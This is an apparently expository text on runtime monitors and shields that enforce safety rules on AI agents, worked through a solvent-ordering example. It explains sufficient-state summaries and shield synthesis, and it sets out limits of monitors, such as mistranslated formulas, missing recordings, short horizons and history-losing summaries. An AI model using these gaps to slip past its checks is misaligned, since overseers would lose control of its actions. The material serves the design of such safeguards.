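The monitor of Winkler and colleagues checks whether the rule would hold if the trace ended now, and whether any continuation could change that result. The rule is *currently true* or *currently false* if a continuation could change the result, and *permanently true* or *permanently false* if none could. If the agent had ordered before the approval, the whole formula would have become `false`, which is permanent. The approval rule on its own becomes permanently true after the approval, so the monitor can stop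 checking it.

Safety properties are never "currently false", because nothing that happens later can repair a violation. A per-step check for such a rule can add the proposed action to the trace and refuse the action if the verdict would be "permanently false". For other rules, "currently false" means that an obligation has not yet been met, and the violation becomes final if the session ends at that point.

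Rewriting also works with numbers. Suppose the trace records each order, *q*, and the total including that order, *p*. The rule is `p = q ∧ G(p′ = p + q′) ∧ G(p ≤ 100)`. After a first order of 10 litres, the first part becomes `p = 10 + q`, which applies to the next step, and the rest stays the same. After ten such orders, the first part is `p = 100 + q`, so the formula carries the running total. An eleventh order of 10 litres makes *p* equal to 110, and the formula becomes `false`. Despite the general undecidability result, rewriting always terminates for this rule because the rule belongs to a class of safety formulas for which Winkler and colleagues prove termination.

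The main alternative to rewriting is to build the whole automaton in advance. Winkler and colleagues compared the two methods on 8,108 pairs of formulas and traces without arithmetic, with a limit of three minutes per pair. Rewriting handled 18% more pairs, mainly because large formulas made the automaton too slow to build. Where both methods succeeded, the automaton was about twice as fast. On 36 problems with arithmetic, rewriting solved 32 and the automaton method solved 19.

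Keeping arithmetic outside the formula can delay a verdict. In an example from the same paper, a number must rise at every step and must equal 2 at some point. After the values 0 and 3, the rule is permanently false. A monitor that treats "the number rises" and "the number equals 2" as unrelated propositions reports only "currently false", because the propositions don't encode the fact that a rising number cannot go from 3 back down to 2. A simple cap avoids this problem because the monitor can detect a violation at the step where it occurs.

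### Checking a plan and checking a trace

A verdict about "any continuation" also covers continuations that could not really happen. For example, when the recycling unit is about to push a full store over the storage limit, the verdict on the limit is still "currently true", because the monitor includes a future in which no more litres arrive.

A monitor that only reports on the trace so far doesn't need a world model, but a check on a complete plan does. Suppose the agent proposes eleven weekly orders of 10 litres for a store that starts empty. The plan lists the orders but not the stock, which also depends on how much the staff use. If they use at least 1 litre a week, they will have used at least 10 litres by the eleventh order, and the store will hold at most 100. If the model also allows weeks in which the staff use nothing, the stock could reach 110, and the checker rejects the plan.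 In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) accept a coarse model for such predictions but require it to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do.

The checker must also cover every branch of a plan. A plan might include an extra order if the supplier offers a discount, or a different drum size if the usual one is out of stock. Ten independent yes-or-no choices give up to 1,024 possible runs, and a violation in any of them makes the plan unsafe. *Model checking* automates this search, but it requires a detailed description of the system, and Winkler and colleagues note that many modern systems are too complex or opaque for engineers to write one.

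A check on the growing trace doesn't need a forecast of what the staff will use, because it can read the current level from a sensor. It allows the eleventh order if the store holds 90 litres or less at that point. But it may stop the agent after ten deliveries for a job that needs eleven. The trace check works well together with a check on the plan, which would have exposed that problem before the first purchase.

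Checking a trace also depends on the recording. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a monitor for the rule that a pilot must read an instruction back within 30 seconds. The monitor reports "not yet violated" until the 30 seconds have passed, and its verdicts apply only to the captured trace. If the recording misses the pilot's reply, the monitor will wrongly report a violation.

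### When the formula is wrong

A monitor can correctly check a formula that does not express the intended rule. `G(order → F entry)` does not require a separate entry for every order, because five orders followed by a single entry satisfy it. To ensure that every order is registered, the laboratory has to give each order a number and require an entry with the same number. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) gives another example, a formula that requires each notification to a user to be followed by the next within 30 days. A system that never sends any notification satisfies this formula, so it does not guarantee regular notifications.

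Such mistakes are common even among people who know the notation. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after a research talk in which a roboticist's introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. When they asked people to translate English sentences into LTL, students got 47% of the answers wrong and researchers 28%. The most common error was omitting "always". Without it, `order → P approve` applies only to the first step. If the first event is a delivery, the formula is satisfied whatever happens next, so the agent may then place any number of orders without approval. Many students also read "until" as if its second condition never had to come true.

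Asking someone to review the formula is a weak safeguard. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people STL specifications for a capture-the-flag game and asked whether every plan that met them would win. Participants chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to accept specifications, so they did worst on those that allowed a losing plan. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve their accuracy.

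Language models can now do much of the translation from English. The system in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), using GPT-4o, reproduced the reference formula exactly in about 95% of cases on three academic benchmarks. Those formulas are short and regular, and industrial requirements are harder to translate. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models translated most of its requirements well but persistently made some errors. For one requirement, they often reversed the "if … then". The same mistake would turn the approval rule into `G(P approve → order)`, which allows unapproved orders and, after an approval, requires an order at every step.

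Sometimes an English sentence has more than one meaning. "Keep the alarm on and order nothing until the officer has inspected the store" might require the alarm to stay on only until the inspection, or permanently. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a translator that keeps the possible meanings for a person to choose between.

People are better at reading formulas than at writing them. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, 15% to 24% of translations from LTL into English were wrong. But the most direct test of a formula is to run it on short traces whose correct verdicts the laboratory already knows. For example, a trace of five orders with one entry should fail the register rule, but a monitor for `G(order → F entry)` would accept it.

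## What the check must remember about the past

After each event, the monitors described so far keep only a rewritten formula, an automaton's current state or a running total, and discard the rest of the trace. This is safe only if what they keep leads to the same verdicts as the full history would, whatever events follow. A summary of the past with this property is a *sufficient state*.

### When a summary is good enough

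A check must be able to update its summary without going back to the history. Fong, in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (2004), expresses this as a compatibility condition. Let α be the function that turns a history into its summary. If two histories *w* and *w′* have the same summary, they must still have the same summary after any further event *a*:

α(*w*) = α(*w′*) implies α(*wa*) = α(*w′a*)

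The number of orders so far meets this condition, since one more order raises the count by one whatever the history was. The total ordered in the last 30 days does not meet it, because the next total also depends on when the earlier orders were made. Suppose one laboratory ordered 10 litres yesterday and another ordered 10 litres 29 days ago, with no other orders. Both totals are 10 litres today, but after a day without orders the first is still 10 litres and the second is 0.

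A summary that a check can update may still omit something important. A count of orders, like the list of approvals discussed earlier, leaves out their sizes. Under a cap of 100 litres on total purchases, another 10-litre order is acceptable after ten orders of 1 litre but not after ten orders of 10 litres. So the summary must also distinguish between any two histories if some sequence of later events would be acceptable after one but not the other.

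*Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) applies the same requirement to language-model agents. For example, an agent may issue a refund only after it has authenticated the customer and checked that the customer owns the account. The history has to include what the tools returned as well as what the agent did. If two agents make identical calls but the ownership check succeeds only for the first, only the first may issue the refund.

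The full history always meets both conditions, but it keeps growing. We can find the smallest sufficient summary by putting two histories in the same group if exactly the same futures are acceptable after both. Any sufficient summary must give histories in different groups different values, so it needs at least as many values as there are groups. The group is itself a sufficient summary. If two histories have the same acceptable futures, they still do after the same event *a* is added to each, so the extended histories also share a group. The minimum number of values a check must distinguish is therefore the number of groups.

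Comparing all possible futures is rarely practical, so Shihab and colleagues give a condition that engineers can check one step at a time. It requires that whenever two histories have the same summary, either both tasks have ended with the same verdict, or both are still running and any given action leads both to the same next summary. They verified this for a small set of tool calls by listing every case, which would not work for an unlimited set.

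### From no memory to full history

Fong used summaries to order security rules by the information they need. If one summary separates every pair of histories that another separates, and some further pairs, a check that keeps the more detailed summary can enforce every rule that the other can, and more. Checks with no memory are at the bottom of this ordering, and they can enforce the limit of 10 litres per order. Checks that keep the full history are at the top and can enforce every rule in Schneider's class.

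Enforcing many useful rules requires remembering only which events have occurred, not their order or number. For example, the *Chinese Wall* policy keeps consultants from advising a company when they have inside knowledge of a competitor. A consultant may open a company's file if they have already opened one of that company's files, or if they have opened none of its competitors' files. A consultant who has read one bank's files, no matter when or how often, may read an oil company's files but not a rival bank's.

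A set cannot count, however. Suppose every order is the same event, "order 10 litres".

1. After the first order, the set of past events contains "order 10 litres".
2. Further orders leave the set unchanged, because it already contains that event.
3. The check therefore treats every order after the first alike, so it permits either none of them or any number.

A set also doesn't record the sequence of events. Under the alarm rule, a delivery is acceptable after *alarm off, alarm on* but not after *alarm off, alarm on, alarm off*, even though the set of past events is the same in both cases. Fong shows that the check can enforce more rules if it may also remove events from the set. It could remove "alarm off" when someone switches the alarm back on, and remove "alarm on" when someone switches it off. But there are still rules that no such scheme can enforce, because a finite collection of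 events has only finitely many subsets.

Two summaries of the past can each keep information that the other loses. Some programming environments, such as the Java Virtual Machine, decide what code may do by looking at the *call stack*, the list of subprograms that have started but not yet finished. A check on the stack can forbid action *b* while subprogram *a* is running. It cannot forbid *b* forever once *a* has run, because *a* disappears from the stack when it finishes. A check that keeps the set of past events can enforce the permanent ban but not the temporary one.

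Fong cautions that these comparisons depend on what counts as an event. If the trace numbers each event by its position, the set becomes {(order, 1), (order, 2), (order, 3)} and so on. This set contains the whole history, so a check that keeps only the set can count to any number. The same would happen if the supplier gave every order a unique reference number. A claim that a rule "needs only a set" therefore means little unless we also know what the events record.

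### How much memory a limit needs

To enforce a lifetime cap of 100 litres on purchases in whole litres, the check only needs to remember the running total. The total has 101 permitted values, from 0 to 100, so it fits in 7 bits. No summary with fewer values would work, because if two histories have totals *i* and *j*, with *i* smaller than *j*, then buying another 100 − *i* litres is acceptable after the first but not the second.

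A cap for each calendar month takes almost as little memory, because the total resets on the first of the month and the check needs only that total and the date. For the chemicals in the drug rules described earlier, the eCFR counts transactions within a calendar month together towards the threshold above which a sale is regulated.

A rolling window needs much more memory, because the check has to subtract each day's amount when that day leaves the window. Suppose the agent may place one order a day of up to 10 whole litres, and may order at most 60 litres in any 30 days. To check today's order, it needs the amounts from the previous 29 days. Each amount has 11 possible values, so the record takes 29 × log₂ 11, or about 100 bits. The 60-litre cap rules out many combinations, and an encoding that skipped them would need fewer than 80 bits, which is still more than ten times what the lifetime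 cap needs.

*Efficient Summing over Sliding Windows* (Ben Basat, Einziger and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this result. An algorithm that takes in a stream of zeros and ones, and always gives the exact number of ones among the last *W* digits, needs at least *W* bits of memory. Suppose two different windows left the memory in the same state. If zeros then arrive until the most recent digit at which the windows differ is the oldest one left, the two counts differ by one. The memory is still the same in both cases, so the algorithm gets at least one count wrong.

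Ben Basat and colleagues approximate the count by dividing the stream into blocks, storing one bit for each block and carrying any remainder over to the next. If an error of up to 5 in either direction is acceptable, their method uses nearly 90% less memory than an exact count. A safety check could use such a count if it also lowered the cap by the largest possible error.

For the solvent, the check can approximate the 30-day total using weekly totals. This may block a permitted order but never allows a forbidden one. From Tuesday to Sunday, the check adds today's order to the totals for the current week so far and the previous four weeks. On Monday, it adds today's order to the totals for the previous five weeks. The sum always covers the last 30 days and at most 6 days more, so if it doesn't exceed 60 litres, neither does the true 30-day total. Each weekly total is between 0 and 60 and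 takes 6 bits, so five of them take 30 bits instead of 100.

However, the check sometimes refuses an acceptable order. Suppose the agent orders 10 litres a day from Monday to Saturday, reaching the cap. The exact rule allows another 10 litres on day 31, a Wednesday, because the first Monday's order has left the window. The weekly check still counts the whole first week, so it refuses every order until day 37, a Tuesday.

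A computer that only has to store and update the record can easily handle 30 bits or 100, so most checks can keep the daily amounts. American pharmacies keep even more. According to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's *CMEA General Information*, a person may not buy more than 9 grams of the restricted cold medicines at retail in a 30-day period. Federal regulations in the eCFR require sellers to keep a logbook with the product, quantity, buyer's name and address, and date and time of nearly every sale. A seller can compute each customer's 30-day total from the quantities, names and dates, but only for its own sales.

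### From a record of orders to the state of the world

The amount of solvent ordered can differ from the amount in the store. Suppose the agent has ordered 120 litres since the store opened. Of these, 20 are still in transit, staff have used 35, and 5 have spoiled and left the building as waste. The store therefore holds 60 litres.

If the cap of 100 litres applies to holdings, a check that only adds up orders is too strict, because the orders already total 120 litres and it would refuse any more. A check that only reads the level in the store would permit four more orders of 10 litres, and if nobody used any solvent before they arrived, the store would hold 60 + 20 + 40 = 120 litres. The check has to count solvent from the moment the agent orders it, because it can refuse an order but can't stop a van that is already on its way. With stock *s*, goods in transit *t* and a proposed order *q*,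 it requires *s* + *t* + *q* ≤ 100, which permits two more orders of 10 litres.

These two variables are easy to update. An order adds to *t*, a delivery moves litres from *t* to *s*, a cancellation reduces *t*, and use reduces *s*. But the totals are correct only if the trace includes all these events. If staff take solvent without recording it, no summary of the trace can give the true stock. The check then needs a sensor or an estimate, either of which may be wrong.

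If each drum expires 90 days after delivery, the check must record how much is left from each delivery date, because the total in store does not determine how much will expire tomorrow. A drum that is too old for experiments may still burn, so a limit meant to prevent fires should count it until somebody takes it away.

The check may also need to count other stocks. Suppose the limit exists because of what someone could do with more than 100 litres, and a substitute would serve equally well. The laboratory holds 25 litres of the substitute and 30 litres of a raw material, every 2 litres of which can make 1 litre of the solvent. The total available is then 60 + 20 + 25 + 15 = 120 litres, although only 60 litres of the named solvent are on the laboratory's shelves. A suitable rule is `G(s + t + v + m/2 ≤ 100)`, where *v* is the amount of the substitute and *m* the amount of the raw material.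 The check must then also control orders for those two chemicals. If several recipes share an ingredient, a fixed sum like this may count the same litre twice, so the check must calculate the largest amount that the stocks could yield together.

### Which variables each rule needs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) divides agent policies into four classes. *Action-local* policies depend only on the current call, so checking them requires no memory. *Relational* policies depend on data that appeared earlier in the trace, such as where an agent got the name of a payee. *Metric* policies limit how long an earlier event, such as an approval, remains valid. *Content-semantic* policies depend on the meaning of free text. According to the paper, monitors that look at the structure of a trace cannot check these policies, so a better record of past calls would not help.

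The table uses a finer division, according to the variables that a check must keep.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the check must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a lifetime total | The agent buys at most 100 litres in all. | Running total |
| Cap over a rolling window | The agent buys at most 60 litres in any 30 days. | Window contents: the amounts from the last 29 days |
| Cap on holdings | The store never holds more than 100 litres. | Net stock, plus goods in transit |
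| Forbidden combination | No consultant reads the files of two competing banks. | Set of items held: the companies whose files the consultant has read |
| Required order of steps | No delivery arrives while the alarm is off. | Stage in the procedure: alarm on or off |
| Restriction on where data may go | No raw invoice rows reach the outside auditor. | Origin of data: the sources of each file |
| Limit on drift | The target stays within 10 litres of its first value. | Fixed baseline: the first value |

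Recording which stage a procedure has reached usually takes very little memory. Fong's example is the *assured pipeline*, in which each data file must pass through a series of programs in an approved order. A check needs to record only which program last processed each file. In the laboratory, a delivery might go through the stages *ordered*, *inspected* and *shelved*, and two bits per delivery would be enough to record the current stage.

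The origin of data takes the most resources to track, because each new file can depend on many older ones. When an agent combines two files, the check must record the sources of both as sources of the result. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a system whose policies can trace these dependencies through any number of steps and across agents.

The *low-water-mark* policy, which Fong also analyses, is an alternative that needs much less memory because it stores only one trust level per program. The level falls to that of the least trustworthy data the program has read, and the program can't write to anything more trusted than that. If two sources can't be ranked against each other, the level falls below both. A program that has read one untrusted web page can therefore no longer update a trusted file, even if the update has nothing to do with the page.

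A fixed baseline needs a single number that the check never updates, though the guarantee then depends on the choice of that number.

### Turning a rule about totals into an invariant

Once the state includes a sufficient summary, a safety property about whole trajectories becomes the invariant that no violation has occurred, because the summary records whether one has. An *accumulator* is a variable that engineers add to the state to carry a running quantity. For the lifetime cap, the accumulator is the running total *p*, and the limit on all purchases becomes the invariant *p* ≤ 100, which a check can test at each step.

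Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns from trial and error to maximise a reward, use this method to train agents that respect limits. Their standard model assumes that the best action depends only on the current state. This assumption fails if the agent must also keep a total within a limit that the state does not show. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, therefore add the remaining safety budget, *z*. It starts at the full budget *d*, and each action reduces it by that action's safety cost *l*:

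*z*₀ = *d*, *z*ₜ₊₁ = (*z*ₜ − *l*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ))/γ

The factor γ lets the designer give later costs less weight. Sootla and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, so the formula was just subtraction. For the solvent, *z* starts at 100, and an eleventh 10-litre order would make it −10. The invariant, *z* ≥ 0, is equivalent to a limit on the final total because costs are never negative, so a total that exceeds the budget stays above it.

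During training, any state with *z* below 0 carries a large penalty. In theory, an infinite penalty would give a policy that respects the limit with probability 1, but the penalty used is finite, and a few runs still broke the limit in some experiments. Sootla and colleagues' method also doesn't prevent violations while the agent is learning. A per-step check can use the same variable more directly, by refusing any action that would make *z* negative.

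Sootla and colleagues also tested agents without the extra variable. In a double-pendulum balancing task, the agent became overcautious, left much of its budget unused and performed considerably worse. In another pendulum task, removing the variable made little difference, because all the runs began in nearly the same position and had similar amounts of budget left at each moment.

A theorem in McMahan and Zhu's *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains this result. They require that the accumulated cost never exceed the budget, and they allow negative costs, such as refuelling a car. They prove that the cumulative cost is a sufficient summary of past costs. A policy that obeys the limit without tracking cumulative cost can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even with one state, two actions and two steps. An agent that doesn't know how much cost it has accumulated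 must either act as if the budget were nearly gone or risk exceeding it.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents. The budget limits the text the agent generates, the calls it makes to other software or the steps it takes, and a message at every turn tells the agent how much remains. Despite these messages, two models with 4 and 9 billion parameters often failed to complete tasks within the budget. They did much better after training that penalised exceeding the budget. Adding the right variable to the state makes it possible for the agent to follow a limit, but it still needs training to do so, or a check that stops it when the budget runs out.

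### The cost in states

Storing an accumulator takes little memory because it only adds bits, but it multiplies the number of possible states, and methods that plan ahead often need to consider every one. If the laboratory's model has 1,000 states, a lifetime cap of 100 litres increases that to 101,000. Separate caps on five chemicals multiply the original number by 101⁵, or about 10.5 billion. The daily amounts for the 30-day window have 11²⁹ combinations, about 1.6 × 10³⁰, before the cap rules some out. Sootla and colleagues list this growth among the limitations of their method, which adds one dimension for each constraint.

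In McMahan and Zhu's analysis, the memory for a complete plan grows in proportion to *H* × *S* × *D*, where *H* is the number of steps, *S* is the number of original states, and *D* is the largest number of different totals the agent could have at any one time. With whole litres and a cap of 100, *D* is at most 101. But if each possible purchase has an arbitrary fractional size, every selection of purchases can give a different total, so 15 yes-or-no decisions can produce 2¹⁵, or 32,768, totals. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on a problem of this size.

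Rounding reduces the number of possible totals. In one of McMahan and Zhu's experiments, a rounded method handled 100 decisions in about 2 seconds, but it could exceed the budget by up to 10%. They show that reducing the budget in advance removes this risk, though the agent may then achieve less. A laboratory that measures orders to the millilitre could round each order up to the next whole litre. The recorded total would then have 101 possible values instead of 100,001 and would never be too low, but each order could waste almost a litre of the allowance.

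McMahan and Zhu also prove that finding the best plan under such a limit is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The classic problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a knapsack is a special case. This result applies to the agent's planning, not to the check, which needs only one addition and one comparison to permit or refuse an order.

Limits on averages can need even finer records. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study agents that must keep a long-run average within a limit, so good periods can make up for bad ones. Their accumulator records the net violation so far in increments of 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of actions in the run. For 10,000 actions, it has about 4 million possible values. Their guarantee is also weaker than a hard cap, because the total violation may keep growing.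 It grows no faster than roughly √*T*, so the average violation per action approaches zero.

Other researchers have objected to the hard cap itself. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a limit that must hold with probability 1 can complicate dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation behind many learning methods. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) separates the safety check from the choice of action. It first calculates, for each possible remaining budget, whether the agent could still finish safely, then removes unsafe actions and lets the agent choose among the rest.

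### Policies on paths

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a similar summary for organisations that run many language-model agents. Each policy is a function π(*A*, *P*, *s**, Σ), where *A* identifies the agent, *P* is the path of steps it has taken, *s** is the next step it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. It must always return the same probability for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

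How much memory a policy needs depends on which inputs it uses. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action it proposes. A rule that high-risk agents need human approval before any external action also uses the path. An information barrier, such as the one between a bank's advisers and its traders, uses all four inputs, because restricted data may reach an agent through another agent. An instruction in an agent's prompt makes violations less likely but can't block them, so it isn't a policy in this sense.

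Rereading the whole path before every step would be slow, so Kaptein and colleagues keep a short *state vector* for each task. It might contain the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has accessed, whether a human has given approval, and the number of steps so far. Updating these values after each step takes a fixed amount of time. They call the vector a sufficient statistic for each policy and state that it is exact for all eight policies in their examples. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

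Whether such a short vector is enough depends on the policies. None of the eight limits an amount over a rolling window, and none tracks the origin of a particular file. A 30-day cap would add 29 more numbers to the vector. The policy against data leaks scores each external message by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, so an agent that has read a confidential file gets the same score for sending out a public brochure as for sending the file itself. The low-water-mark policy saves memory in the same way and has the same drawback.

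The proposed measure of overall risk also leaves out part of the history. At each step, Kaptein and colleagues combine the policies' scores into the probability that the step violates at least one of them, so scores of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The organisation limits the expected sum of these combined scores across all tasks, but the sum includes only the final step of each task. Suppose an agent is allowed to send an email with a score of 0.6 and then finishes by saving a harmless note with a score of 0. The task adds nothing to the total, even though the risky email was sent. To fix this, the state vector would need another accumulator, such as the highest score of any step so far in the task.

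## Shields: refusing actions that make a later violation unavoidable

A check can use the correct stock level and still act too late. Suppose the store holds 85 litres of solvent, another 10 are in transit and can't be cancelled, and the agent tries to order 10 more. A check that counts only the stock in hand calculates a total of 95 and permits the order. If nobody uses any solvent, the store will hold 105 litres after the last delivery, and by then the check can't prevent this by refusing an action.

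The earlier formula, *s* + *t* + *q* ≤ 100, solves this particular problem, but someone had to think of including the vans. A *shield* is a per-step check that a computer calculates from a world model. It refuses any action after which the agent could no longer be sure of preventing a violation. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed the idea in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for systems that respond continually to inputs, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted it to agents that learn by trial and error.

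### Turning the rule into a game

The calculation starts from the automaton for the rule and a second automaton that is a *conservative abstraction* of the world, a coarse model that includes everything the real world can do. For the deliveries, the model only needs to include the fact that each order arrives on some later day, without probabilities or delivery dates.

The computer pairs the states of the two automata, so that each combined state describes both the rule and the world. It then treats these states as positions in a game between the agent and its environment, meaning everything the agent doesn't control. The environment chooses when orders arrive, the agent chooses what to order, and the agent wins if the rule is never violated. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst behaviour the model allows, so an agent that can win the game can also keep the rule when the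 modelled environment is less hostile.

To find the states from which the agent can win, the computer deletes all the others. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Start with all the states in which the rule holds.
2. Delete any state in which every available action could lead, through some move of the environment, to a state outside the remaining set.
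3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can choose actions that keep the rule satisfied whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is in this region.

In the delivery game, a state consists of the stock *s* and the goods in transit *t*. With 85 litres in stock and 20 in transit, the rule still holds, but the environment can deliver all 20 and the agent can't stop it. The procedure deletes this state and all others where *s* + *t* exceeds 100, so the shield refuses the order. This calculation produces the same formula that earlier had to be worked out by reasoning.

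The real world may do something that the abstraction excludes, as when a colleague carries in a drum. Alshiekh et al. count such a play of the game as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in worlds that match the model. The safety guarantee therefore no longer holds once the world departs from the model.

### A game worked by hand

Suppose staff return up to 3 litres to the store each morning, in whole litres. The agent then either places an order, which arrives the same day, or disposes of up to 5 litres. The model excludes withdrawals to represent the worst case, where the stock falls only through disposal. The state is the stock each morning before returns, and the limit is again 100 litres.

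The first pass deletes 98, 99 and 100 litres, because a return of 3 litres would break the limit before the agent could act. The second pass deletes nothing. From 97 litres, a return of 3 litres raises the stock to 100, and the agent can then dispose of 3 litres or more, so the next morning starts at 97 or below. The agent can also keep the next morning's stock at 97 or below from any lower starting stock. The winning region is therefore a stock of at most 97 litres before returns.

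After the morning's returns, the shield permits only actions that leave at most 97 litres for the next day. At 90 litres, the agent may order up to 7, and at 99 litres, it must dispose of at least 2. Doing nothing is forbidden in the second case, so this shield must be able to start a disposal itself, unless the agent always chooses a permitted action.

If the agent can dispose of only 2 litres a day, the first pass deletes the same three states, but the second also deletes 97, because a return of 3 litres and a disposal of 2 lead to 98, which is already deleted. Each later pass deletes the next lower level for the same reason, until the 99th deletes the empty store. No stock is safe for ever, because on the worst day 3 litres arrive and the agent can remove only 2. If the store starts empty, the environment can force a violation on the 99th morning, when a return of 3 litres raises the stock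 from 98 to 101.

Alshiekh and colleagues solved a larger game of this kind, with 602 states, for a hot-water tank. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and each time the valve opens or closes it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The resulting shield doesn't let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100.

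### Before or after the agent's choice

In what Alshiekh and colleagues call *preemptive* shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before the agent chooses. In *post-posed* shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces any unsafe choice. This works even for an agent that has finished training and can't take such a list as input. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

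Replacing actions complicates training. If the agent proposes an unsafe order and the shield substitutes a smaller one, the designer can penalise the unsafe proposal or credit it with the reward the substitute earned. With the second option, the agent may keep making unsafe proposals indefinitely. Neither option guarantees that the trained agent will be safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

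Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, given the abstraction. A shield refuses an action only if, in some world consistent with the model and everything observed so far, that action would leave a chance of violation whatever the agent did next. Any shield that permitted the action therefore could not guarantee safety.

This is weaker than transparency, which requires a monitor to leave every acceptable run alone. In the delivery example, staff might have used 5 litres before the last van arrived, and the refused order would then have done no harm. If the winning region includes the starting state, a shield that gives up transparency can enforce some rules that fail the test of Basin and colleagues, such as a cap on stock that can grow without any action by the agent.

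The first experiments with learning agents, in 2017, were small. Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for two grid worlds in 2 and 0.6 seconds, for a simulated car in 2 seconds and for the water tank in under a second. The car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations of two rules about surfacing but did not change the agent's score. In the water tank experiment, agents found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but considerably sooner with it.

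### Accepting a small risk

A shield that assumes the worst refuses any action that could lead to an unavoidable violation, however improbable. If every van has a one-in-a-million chance of spilling its load, a shield enforcing a rule against spills would block every order. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) therefore use a model that gives the probability of each outcome. For each action, they calculate the probability of a violation if the agent makes the safest possible choices afterwards.

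A shield can compare each action's risk of leading to a violation with that of the safest available action. For a chosen number δ between 0 and 1, it permits an action if δ times the action's risk is no greater than the lowest risk available. If the safest action has a risk of 1% and δ is 0.5, the shield permits risks of up to 2%. With δ = 1 it permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits every action.

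Because the threshold is relative, the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. But the same δ can permit very different levels of risk. Any δ above 0 blocks every risky action if the safest action has no risk, but δ = 0.5 permits a risk of up to 80% if the safest action has a risk of 40%.

Jansen and colleagues tested the method on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where a violation means a ghost catches the player. During 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of games without a shield and 84% with one. With two ghosts in a larger maze, the shield raised the win rate from 4% to 40%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games either way, but the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340.

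The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which wasn't far enough to stop several ghosts from surrounding the player. As with the vans, a check with a short horizon can approve a move whose consequences lie just beyond it. Jansen and colleagues limited the horizon because the probability of an eventual violation is often 1 over an unlimited run, and because errors in a learned model accumulate as it predicts further ahead.

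### From one decision to a whole run

A limit on the risk of each decision doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be applied to deliveries. Suppose a delivery has three stages, and the last carries an unavoidable 10% risk of a spill. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a slow route with no risk or a shortcut with a 10% risk. The laboratory accepts an overall risk of 20%.

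If the agent takes the first shortcut and is careful afterwards, the risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a check on that decision permits it. If nothing spills, the same calculation at the second stage gives 0.19, and the check permits the second shortcut too. Each figure is correct only if the agent is careful from then on. An agent that takes both shortcuts has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27.

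The second shortcut is acceptable only if the agent didn't take the first, so the check needs a running total of the added risk. The *optimistic shield* of Heck and colleagues keeps one. The safest course has a risk of 0.1, which leaves an allowance of 0.1 for added risk. The first shortcut uses 0.09 of it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, bringing the total to 0.171, which exceeds the allowance, so the shield refuses it.

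Even this record is not enough when a run can branch by chance. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two suppliers handles an order. With either supplier, the agent can follow a safe procedure or take a shortcut that always causes a spill, and the laboratory accepts a 50% risk of a spill. An agent that would take the shortcut with only one of the suppliers meets this limit, but an agent that would take it with both is certain to cause a spill. The shield observes only the supplier that the coin selects, so it cannot distinguish these agents when they take the shortcut. If it permits the shortcut with both suppliers, it is unsafe, and if it forbids the shortcut with either one, it interferes with an acceptable agent that would take the shortcut only with that supplier.

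Heck and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield that is both safe and maximally permissive. This is because such a limit applies to all the runs an agent could produce, like the limits on averages discussed earlier, while a shield observes only one run.

The shield must therefore make an assumption about the runs it doesn't observe. The optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in those runs, so it permits the shortcut with both suppliers and fails to keep the limit. A *pessimistic shield* assumes the worst behaviour and keeps the limit, but in the experiments it permitted only the safest actions.

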